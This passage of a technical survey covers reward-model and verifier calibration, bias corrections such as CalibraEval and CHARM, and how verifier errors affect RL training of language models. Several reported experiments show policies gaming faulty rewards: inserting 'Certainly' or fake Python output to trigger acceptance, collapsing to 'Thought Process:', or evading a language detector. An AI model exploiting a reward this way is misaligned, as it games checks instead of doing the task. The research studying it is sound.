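- $s_0$, in the original arrangement;
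- $s_1$, with the two options in the opposite order, each keeping its letter;
- $s_2$, with the letters in their original places but the two answers exchanged.

They then look for a function $g$ that never decreases and makes the answers to these questions agree. Over all the pairs, it minimizes the sum of

$$[g(s_0) + g(s_2) - 1]^2 + [g(s_0) - g(s_1)]^2 - \lambda\,[g(s_0) - g(s_2)]^2.$$

The first term is zero if the judge's preference stays with the same answer when the letters change, and the second is zero if the order makes no difference. A function that always returned one half would make both terms zero, so the last term rewards keeping the probabilities apart. Li and colleagues fit $g$ at the observed probabilities by gradient descent, then use isotonic regression to extend it to other probabilities.

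Suppose a judge gives option A an 80 percent chance when A labels the first answer and 60 percent when it labels the second. The two probabilities add up to 140 percent instead of 100, so the judge favors the letter A. Changing them to 60 and 40 percent would make the verdicts consistent. So would changing them to 90 and 10 percent, and the last term of CalibraEval's objective favors this more extreme solution. Consistency doesn't determine how often the preferred answer is better, so CalibraEval removes a bias without calibrating the judge in the strict sense.

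CalibraEval does little about length bias. In the CaLLM experiments on PKU, it reduced position error from 12.3 to 7.7, but length error only from 22.5 to 20.5.

### Reward models that overrate particular sources

Reward models can also overrate the answers of particular language models. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared average rewards with Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings, which summarize users' votes. It found that Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preference data, sometimes received higher rewards than much stronger models.

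CHARM takes a model that the reward model overrates and uses Elo ratings to compute how often it should beat GPT-4o-mini. It then finds the constant $\Delta$ that, when added to all of the overrated model's rewards, makes the reward model's average predicted win rate match the Elo-based rate. CHARM uses the adjusted rewards to pick the winner on 20,000 prompts and retrains the reward model on the results. Retraining is necessary because the reward model has to score new answers without knowing which model wrote them.

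Training with the adjustment raised the Skywork reward model's accuracy on the chat questions of the RM-Bench benchmark from 68.7 to 73.9 percent. Training on the same answers without the adjustment gave 68.9 percent, so the adjustment accounted for nearly all the gain. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences from the adjusted reward model raised its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 72.1 to 74.5. Using preferences from the original reward model gave 72.3.

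CHARM matches one average for one pair of models. This is the global balance described earlier, which is weaker than calibration. The constant is also the same for all prompts, although the reward model's error on this pair was nearly three times as large on factual questions as on mathematics and reasoning. Fitting a separate constant for each of six kinds of prompt improved RM-Bench accuracy by another 0.9 points.

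| | Labels or outside data | What the correction matches | Strictly calibrated? | Policy trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaLLM | Human choice for each comparison | Frequencies within groups | Approximately, within groups | No |
| Post-hoc Reward Calibration | None | Average reward at every length | No | Yes |
| CalibraEval | None | Verdicts across orders and letters | No | No |
| CHARM | Elo ratings of two models | One average win rate | No | Yes |

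### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Correcting for one feature can increase what a policy gains from another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a public reward model. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four runs at each penalty. They compared the trained policies on length, stated confidence and factual accuracy.

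The strongest penalty shortened answers from an average of 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for answers in the model's own words, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with its AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused those changes.

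Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the penalty's effect on hedging. Caveats make an answer longer, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to favor the confident answers that remain. The experiment doesn't fully isolate this mechanism, because shorter answers also leave less room to work toward the right fact, which could lower accuracy even if the reward model had no preference for confidence. The experiment used a small policy and a fixed penalty, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other corrections.

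A calculation with the exact solution of the training objective shows how substitution can occur even when the correction itself is perfect. Suppose a reward model adds one point for a long answer and one point for an assertive answer, and neither feature improves quality. The starting policy's long answers usually hedge and its short ones are usually assertive:

| | Hedged | Assertive |
|---|---|---|
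| Long | 40% | 10% |
| Short | 10% | 40% |

Training at $\beta = 1$ raises the share of assertive answers from 50 to 61 percent. If developers first remove the whole bonus for length, the same training raises it to 73 percent. The bonus for assertiveness hasn't changed, but the bonus for length had partly offset it by favoring hedged answers. The correction raises the covariance that governs the push toward assertiveness under weak pressure from $0.25 - 0.15 = 0.10$ to $0.25$.

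The same correction to the same reward model can increase or reduce assertiveness, depending on the starting policy. If the policy's long answers were usually assertive and its short ones usually hedged, in the same proportions, training on the original reward would raise the assertive share to 83 percent. Removing the length bonus would lower that share to 73 percent.

A length penalty could also favor sycophancy, because sycophantic answers can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. However, the penalty didn't measurably favor sycophancy in their training runs.

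### Features that accompany quality

A correction can also remove too much. Long answers sometimes earn higher rewards because they contain more useful detail, and a method that removes the whole relationship between length and reward also removes this justified part.

Huang and colleagues assume that true quality doesn't depend on length. Applied to padding, their subtraction gives padded and plain answers the same average score, whatever their true quality. With the padding judge, this removes the wrong preference of 0.12 for padded answers but doesn't produce the correct preference of 0.20 for plain ones. With the even-handed judge, whose averages of 0.40 and 0.60 were already right, it removes the correct preference. If the padded answers had been better, the subtraction would have removed that difference too.

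How much credit length deserves can't be determined from a judge's comparisons, so methods without labels have to assume an amount. Huang and colleagues assume zero. CaLLM instead estimates the amount from human choices and keeps as much of the preference for length as those choices support.

CHARM may have overcorrected for style. In the original training pairs, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in winning answers as in losing ones. After the adjustment they appeared only 0.6 times as often, and the ratio for bold text fell from 1.24 to 0.87. Zhu and colleagues present this as evidence that the adjustment reduces reliance on style, but a reward model trained on the new pairs could learn to penalize emojis. Establishing whether that penalty is justified would require labels comparing similar answers with and without emojis.

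Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection. If a correction targets the right thing but is too large, scaling it down fixes the problem. If the feature it uses mixes something useful with something useless, as length mixes detail with filler, scaling down generally doesn't help, because a smaller correction restores both. Developers can tell the two causes apart by applying different fractions of the correction and measuring how the quality of the policy's answers changes.

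Fitting a correction to pooled answers from different prompts can also introduce a bias. Suppose answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and both receive a reward of 1, while answers to another have 300 and 400 words and both receive 3. Length makes no difference to the reward on either prompt. But a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.8 points per 100 words, and subtracting it gives the shorter answer the higher reward on both prompts. Fitting the correction to differences between answers to the same prompt avoids this.

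Lamparth and colleagues applied Huang and colleagues' method to five real reward models and found a similar problem. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation between length and reward over all answers fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But only the correlation within individual prompts affects training and best-of-N, and there the four strongest models ended up favoring shorter answers. For three of them, this correlation was stronger than the original one. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, all five models favored longer answers after the correction, and in one case best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points.

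### Checking a correction on the policy it produces

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from a harmful one. They construct four starting policies and keep the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same. Every score computed from those answers is therefore identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. Yet training on the corrected reward succeeds with the first policy, and with the second it succeeds but increases another bias. With the third, training shifts to another bias without improving quality, and with the fourth it overcorrects.

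They also prove that measuring one policy trained on the original reward and one trained on the corrected reward is enough to distinguish these outcomes. This follows almost directly from their definitions of the outcomes, which are based on changes in true quality and in other unwanted features. Applying the result requires someone to measure true quality and list the features in advance.

The proposed remedy is to train a policy briefly on the corrected reward, or use that reward to select answers by best-of-N, and compare the results with those from the original reward. Developers should track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, regardless of which one the correction targets, and repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families. They should also report how much the correction changed the overall size of the rewards, because smaller rewards act like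 weaker optimization pressure and can make all the biases appear to shrink.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that the trained policy improved, but they didn't track a stated list of other features, and none measured the policy's confidence. Even a complete test covers only the features on its list. CaLLM's search for unnamed groups could widen that coverage, but its effect on a trained policy is untested.

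## Experiments on which errors do the damage

The harm a judge's errors do depends on the policy, so measuring it requires training one. The most informative experiments start with a perfect verifier and add errors deliberately, so researchers can compare the reward a policy earns with its real accuracy. These verifiers return only 0 or 1, so their ECE equals the share of answers they misjudge. If calibration alone decided the outcome, verifiers with similar error rates would train similar policies.

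### Random errors

A verifier's errors are random if it accepts all correct answers with one probability, the true-positive rate, and all incorrect answers with another, the false-positive rate. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the direction of training depends on the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, a difference known as Youden's index, $J$.

On average, a correct answer earns a reward equal to the true-positive rate, and an incorrect one earns the false-positive rate. Only the difference between these averages affects GRPO, and that difference is $J$. Let $p$ be the policy's probability of giving a wrong answer to a prompt, $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards on that prompt, and $\eta$ the learning rate. In the simplest case, with small steps and large groups of answers,

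$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2.$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive as long as the policy gives both right and wrong answers. Wrong answers therefore become rarer if $J$ is positive and more common if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, training does not push the policy either way.

Random errors shrink the verifier's other preferences by the same factor. In the padding example, that factor is 0.6 for the verifier that erred at random on 20 percent of answers.

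Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while randomly flipping unit test results. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The starting model solved 12.8 percent of the validation problems on its first attempt. The ECE column below follows from the error rates and that starting accuracy.

| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | ECE at the start | Accuracy after training |
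|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 0.19 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 0.09 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 0.61 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.2% |

Accuracy after training follows $J$ much more closely than it follows ECE. The verifier that accepts 70 percent of wrong programs and the one with a $J$ of −0.1 both misjudge about 60 percent of the starting policy's answers. The policy improved slightly with the first and almost stopped solving problems with the second.

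With the two verifiers that have a $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The start of training explains this better than the long-run rates in Rad and colleagues' theory, which they connect it to. Those rates imply the opposite, since wrong answers eventually die out faster when a verifier never rejects a correct one. At the start of training, the size of the updates matters. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in a group, so a reward counts for more when few answers earn one. On a prompt the policy solves 12.8 percent of the time, in groups of eight as in the experiment, the verifier with only false negatives produces an initial update about 25 percent larger on average than the other.

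The difference in ECE between these two verifiers can't explain the gap. GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so replacing 0 and 1 with any two other numbers in the same order leaves the update unchanged. Recalibrating either verifier would therefore lower its ECE without changing the trained policy.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the speed of learning but not the final result, as long as $J$ is positive. Their runs are too short to confirm that the final result stays the same, because every noisy run ended below the clean one.

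### Systematic errors

An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid such an error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random and systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), using arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used four answers to each of 64 new problems. The table shows the share of correct answers on 500 further problems.

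| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use the LaTeX marker for displayed equations | 85.2% | 93.0% |
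| Rejects answers without that marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the truth | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives lowered Qwen's accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of these errors as a delay, because the policy approaches the accuracy of clean training, only more slowly. That description fits OLMo less well. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers at random, the model was still 13.5 points below the clean run after 500 steps.

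Systematic false negatives do little damage if the policy can find another way to present a correct answer. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer it detected as English. At first this excluded nearly all correct answers, but some got through. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. If a verifier rejected every correct answer to some type of problem, however it was presented, the policy could not learn from those problems.

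Systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier accepted answers close to the truth, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100 percent by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so GRPO had no differences to learn from and accuracy stalled. When the word "Certainly" triggered the false positives, the policy opened its answers with that word and continued with mostly correct reasoning, but accuracy again stalled. When the trigger was "python", the policy wrote Python-like code, made up a number as the code's output, and gave that number as its answer.

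The same pattern appeared with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. The error rate at the start did not predict the collapse, because few of the starting model's answers triggered the error.

### Why some false positives cause collapse

To explain why "python" did more harm than "Certainly", Egashira and colleagues introduce the conditional advantage of a trigger. Let $S_t$ be the answers that contain trigger $t$, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that a perfect verifier would give answer $y$, meaning its correct reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread. The conditional advantage is

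$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

It is positive if answers with the trigger are correct more often than the average answer to the same prompts, and negative if they are correct less often.

This quantity compares the direction the faulty verifier pushes the policy with the direction it should push. If a verifier accepts every answer with the trigger, those answers earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn, on average, their accuracy, $a$. The reward tilt toward the trigger is therefore $1 - a$, which is positive unless the other answers are always correct. The correct tilt has the same sign as the conditional advantage, so when that advantage is negative, the verifier rewards a behavior that makes answers worse.

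Egashira and colleagues then trained about 60 OLMo policies, each with a different three-token trigger phrase that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of the starting model's answers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while phrases with a positive one mostly led to a plateau.

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Share of starting answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
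| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the trained policy stopped using it. The formula for the tilt suggests why frequency matters. As the policy gets better at arithmetic, $a$ rises and the advantage of using the trigger shrinks, so a rare trigger may lose its advantage before the policy has produced it often enough to learn it.

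Collapse also became less likely when the verifier accepted the trigger only some of the time. When it accepted wrong answers containing "python" with 80 percent probability, training slowed considerably but didn't collapse completely. At 50 percent, the result was close to clean training. If answers with "python" are almost always wrong and the verifier accepts them with probability $\rho$, their average reward is about $\rho$. Training therefore shifts the policy away from them once its other answers are correct more often than that, which is impossible when $\rho$ is 1.

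How much harm a verifier error does can depend on the policy being trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as well as it would have with a perfect verifier. But when the verifier accepted answers close to the correct one, this model's accuracy declined at nearly every tolerance, whereas the base models' accuracy had only stalled.

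A comparison of tolerances shows most directly that fewer errors can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues started with the verifier that accepted answers within a certain distance of the truth on either side. They then removed half of that range, so that the verifier accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This one-sided verifier accepted only some of the wrong answers that the two-sided one did, so it had a lower error rate on the starting policy and therefore a lower ECE. Yet it trained worse policies, especially with OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range systematically pushes the policy toward overestimates or underestimates, whereas the two-sided range rewards errors in either direction equally.

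The researchers also tested a verifier that accepted any answer within a certain length range. Most ranges were hard for the policies to hit, and the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30 percent, which only delayed learning. Ranges near 300, the average length that clean training produces, led to more exploitation and a lower plateau. Reward models that favor length usually give higher scores to longer answers over a wide range, which is probably easier to learn than a narrow target.

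Occasionally using a perfect verifier limited the damage. With one on every tenth step, training that had plateaued was only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Natural errors in code tests

The researchers in these experiments chose simple errors in advance. By contrast, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already exist in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks. MBPP has about three tests per task, so some wrong programs pass. An extension, MBPP+, has about 105 per task.

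Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks, in five 400-step runs with the original tests as the reward and five with the extra tests. Training on the original tests raised the average reward by 8.37 percentage points compared with training on the extra tests. On 292 new tasks, all scored with the extra tests, the two sets of policies differed by only 0.20 points. The upper confidence limit for the harm from training on the original tests was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point threshold Zhang had set beforehand.

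Some of the extra tests are faulty, so a program that fails one may still be correct. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed extra tests and classified 48 percent as wrong. The original tests therefore rewarded wrong programs, and this error was systematic because the same wrong program passes them every time.

Yet the policy didn't learn to make such mistakes more often. Their share of the rewarded programs did not grow over 400 steps, or over 800 steps in follow-up runs with two other models. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, and on the task where the most wrong programs passed, the 55 that Zhang had confirmed as wrong were all different. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is usually useless on the next, so the policy probably had no general habit to learn. GRPO also gives every passing program the same reward, right or wrong, so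 it favors wrong programs over right ones only by chance, except in groups where every passing program is wrong. Those made up about 12 to 14 percent of the groups with at least one passing program.

Most of the false positives came from a minority of tasks. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the starting model and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 training tasks where this check found a problem, 46 percent of the rewarded programs later failed the extra tests, compared with 2 percent on the other tasks.

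The result is reassuring only for small models and short tasks. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Even the runs with better tests raised accuracy on new MBPP tasks by less than 3 points, which left little room for harm to appear. For one of the two models in the longer runs, Zhang estimates a 63 percent chance that the experiment would miss a rise of about four points in the share of false positives.

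### Agreement across studies

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, finds broad support for this division. Random errors mostly slow learning, and false positives that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger either lower accuracy gradually or have a limited effect, as in Zhang's experiment.

The review includes exploitable errors that nobody planted. One language-model judge tended to accept answers that began with phrases typical of careful reasoning, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Both judges' errors had a clear direction, and the policies learned to exploit them.

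The division explains some results that seem to contradict each other. Lv and colleagues found that flipping the rewards on 40 percent of the questions lowered a model's accuracy on a mathematics test only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. Zhu and Kang found that wrong answer keys lowered scores by up to 9.8 points on average across five tests. Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhu and Kang's wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes, so training rewarded errors that the model already tended to make.

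Random errors can still lower the final result. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, which used a fixed training budget and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, these errors lowered the result by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the noise. The penalty helps explain why longer training might not recover the loss. In the exact solution of the penalized objective, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{\beta J}$, so a verifier with a smaller $J$ leads to lower accuracy at the same optimization pressure. Other settings may have caused part of the loss, since restoring a common limit on update size recovered about 6 points in a short test.

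Other results fit the theory poorly. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points, even though $J$ was zero. The gains mostly disappeared on a newer test, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether the cause was a quirk of the optimizer, exposure to the test problems before training, or the strength of the model.

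The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics tasks. The general pattern is therefore more certain than any particular threshold, such as how much random noise training can tolerate.

### Errors that do no harm

Some wrong rewards don't affect training, and a few speed it up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by their effect on how quickly the policy's true quality rises. They analyze a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest version, where each answer has its own adjustable logit (the number that determines its probability), the logit changes at the rate

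$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward, and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward.

The formula shows why two kinds of error are usually harmless. If a bad answer's reward is too high but still below the policy's average, its logit falls anyway. If the starting policy hardly ever gives an answer, a wrong reward for it has little effect for a long time. The "python" collapse is consistent with this, because a trigger that starts out uncommon can still be common enough for training to amplify it.

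An error that lowers the reward of a mediocre answer can help, because that answer can otherwise slow the policy's progress toward the best one. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20 percent, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The mediocre answer's logit rises at a rate of $0.20 \times 1.42 = 0.284$, and the best answer's at $0.01 \times 1.62 = 0.016$, so the policy first concentrates on the mediocre answer. The average reward is then close to 0.8. The best answer's logit now rises at a rate of only about 0.2 times a tiny probability, and progress almost stops.

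If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 too, that answer's logit falls from the start and the policy moves directly toward the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. A judge that gave the mediocre answer its true value would be more accurate but train the policy more slowly. By the same reasoning, giving a moderate reward to a common bad answer can stall training, even if the best answer still has the highest reward.

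An experiment with partial credit shows the same effect in a language model. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow instructions such as starting the response with a verb, two at a time. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the response followed both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the strict reward led it to learn both. When it initially followed the two about equally often, both rewards usually worked. There were exceptions, including some where partial credit succeeded and the strict reward failed.

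The classification is only modestly better than ordinary accuracy for choosing reward models. Shang and colleagues changed the usual measure of ranking accuracy so that a mistake doesn't count if the wrongly preferred answer still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the ground truth. The new measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement was still below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

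### The case for calibration

The strongest experimental case for calibration comes from the SWE-RM project. Shum and colleagues compared two learned verifiers, A and B, that were almost equally good at choosing the best of several attempts to fix a software problem. Choosing with A raised the share of solved problems by 4.7 percentage points, and choosing with B by 4.5. But when the verifiers were used as rewards for reinforcement learning, the policy trained on A improved steadily, while training on B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

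Verifier B had about three times the ECE of verifier A. It gave unexpectedly low scores to many successful attempts and high scores to many failed ones. Shum and colleagues cite this difference along with the gradient argument, to which the padding judge is a counterexample.

But verifier B was also worse at ranking. Its AUC was 0.095 lower, so it put a failed attempt above a successful one more often. No increasing recalibration function could have corrected its ranking. Each verifier also trained on 20,000 attempts, but A's came from several models and several collections of problems, with two successes for every failure. B's came from a single collection and from a model other than the one that produced the test attempts, with four failures for every success. Verifier B may have learned to favor features that went with success only in that collection. Shum and colleagues didn't examine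 which kinds of attempt it overrated, so a directional bias could also explain the collapse.

They later trained another policy on a reward model that they describe as poorly calibrated. The table shows the percentage of tasks that this policy solved on four tests, compared with policies trained on SWE-RM alone and on unit tests alone.

| Test | SWE-RM | Unit tests | Poorly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
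| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 20.4 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.0 | 33.3 | 21.0 |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 18.8 | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| Terminal Bench | 31.3 | 30.0 | 15.0 |

The differences are large, but this run doesn't isolate the effect of calibration either, because the poorly calibrated model also had a lower AUC and was trained on only 5,000 attempts, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM. The experiments do show that a model's success at picking the best attempt isn't enough to tell whether it will provide a good reward for training.

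Most experiments on trained policies vary which answers a judge gets wrong, and few vary its calibration while keeping the direction of its errors fixed. An experiment could do the latter by recalibrating verifier B with a strictly increasing function, then training one policy on the original scores and another on the recalibrated ones. Both sets of scores would rank every attempt identically, so any difference between the policies would come from the spacing of the scores. Even a large change in ECE might have little effect, because the training algorithm normalizes the scores within each group, which cancels any linear rescaling.

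Shum and colleagues already had two reward models that came close to meeting these conditions. They trained one on equal numbers of successes and failures, and the other on eight failures for every success. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the two models had similar AUCs (0.782 and 0.778), and the attempts they selected solved similar shares of the problems (60.8 and 60.2 percent), but their ECEs were 0.132 and 0.349. Shum and colleagues report no policies trained on this pair.

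## When training moves the policy beyond the calibration data

A judge's calibration depends on the mix of answers it is judging, and training changes that mix. The padding judge was exactly calibrated on the starting policy's answers but 16 points overconfident once the policy padded every answer.

The change in calibration can be calculated. Let $w(y)$ be an answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let $c(y)$ again be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. For answers with the score $s$, let $C_{\text{old}}(s)$ and $C_{\text{new}}(s)$ be the shares that are good under each policy. Then

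$$C_{\text{new}}(s) - C_{\text{old}}(s) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(c,\, w \mid s)}{\mathbb{E}[w \mid s]},$$

where the covariance and the average are over the old policy's answers. If good and bad answers with the same score become more common by the same factor on average, the covariance is zero and the judge stays calibrated, however far the policy has moved. If the bad ones gain more, the judge becomes overconfident at that score. A judge with no grouping loss can't lose its calibration this way, because its score already contains everything the answer reveals about whether it is good.

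Training on a directionally biased judge tends to make the covariance negative. Answers with the overrated feature become more common, so the judge overrates more of the policy's answers.

Training can turn a judge's small average error into a large one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a policy that rarely gives bad answers and a judge that prefers them. Suppose good answers have a true value of 0 and a score of 0, while bad ones have a true value of −1 and a score of 1. If 1 percent of the starting policy's answers are bad, the judge overrates the policy's answers by only 0.02 on average. In the exact solution of the training objective, the share of bad answers rises to 7 percent at a pressure of $\beta = 2$ and 60 percent at $\beta = 5$. At $\beta = 5$, the average overrating is 1.2, sixty times what a test before training would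 find.

Researchers observed this divergence well before language models became the main application of reward modeling. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an experiment in which a new agent learned to play an Atari game from a fully trained, frozen reward model. The reward model's scores for the agent rose while the agent's actual game score collapsed.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured the calibration of a reward model for English summaries. Translating the summaries into French, Spanish or German raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 14.5 to 20.0 percent and lowered its accuracy from 72.3 to 65.7 percent. Translating only the texts to be summarized lowered the ECE to 10.8 percent, so the harm to calibration came from changing the answers rather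 than the prompts. When they altered random words instead, overconfidence was worst for moderately altered summaries, because accuracy fell first and confidence fell to match it only when the text was heavily garbled. Training moves a policy away from the judge's data gradually, so the policy may spend much of its training in the range where the judge's confidence is least reliable. Unlike training, however, neither translation nor random alteration favors answers that the judge overrates.

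Collecting more labels before training the policy doesn't necessarily help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model whose weights can't be set to match human preferences exactly. Training it on unlimited labels would give the best approximation for the starting policy's answers. A different approximation is generally best for a later policy's answers, so the error on those answers remains.

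### A judge calibrated on other models' answers

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tracked a judge's calibration throughout training. The judge, FxAI-DM, is a 26-billion-parameter model built by their company, FuturixAI. It reads a math problem and a solution, but not the reference answer, and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. They asked it each question with the options in both orders, averaged the results, and applied Platt scaling fitted to 1,024 labeled solutions written by four other models. They then froze the judge.

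A control judge used the same backbone as FxAI-DM, Qwen3.8-27B, with the same prompt and calibration procedure. It took its probability from the language model's ordinary output probabilities for the option letters, while FxAI-DM has an output layer trained for making decisions.

Agnihotri and Kapoor used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-1.7B by GRPO for 100 steps on 5,584 problems. They also checked all 25,600 answers in each run against the answer key, but did not use the results in the reward. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems, and each judge's errors on the answers its policy produced during training.

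| Reward used in training | MATH500 accuracy | On-policy ECE | On-policy Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% | | |
| Random | 72.8% | | |
| Control judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.106 |
| FxAI-DM | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | | |

Rewards from FxAI-DM trained the policy about as well as rewards from the answer key, and much better than random rewards. This is good evidence that a frozen judge can provide a useful reward on answers from a model it wasn't calibrated on. But the experiment doesn't establish that better calibration produced a better policy. The policy trained with FxAI-DM scored 1.3 points higher than the one trained with the control judge, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 3.1 ($p = 0.16$), and re-evaluating the same policy could change its score by about a point.

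Even a clear lead for FxAI-DM wouldn't show that calibration was the cause, because FxAI-DM also ranked answers better. Its on-policy AUC was 0.956, compared with 0.943 for the control. When only one of the eight answers to a problem was correct, FxAI-DM ranked it first 59 percent of the time, and the control did so 52 percent of the time. Better ranking couldn't help much in the 57 percent of groups where the answers were all correct or all wrong.

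Both judges underrated the policy's answers on average. For all 100 steps, FxAI-DM's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, and the control's stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below. Since these gaps barely changed, they probably came from the switch to a new model and new problems, not from training. The experiment is therefore a stronger test of whether calibration transfers between models than of whether it survives heavy optimization.

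The share of correct answers may explain the direction of the error. Suppose correct answers receive the same distribution of scores on two sets of problems, and so do wrong answers, but the share of correct answers changes from $q_0$ to $q_1$. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the judge should state for a given answer then change by

$$\log\frac{q_1}{1-q_1} - \log\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}.$$

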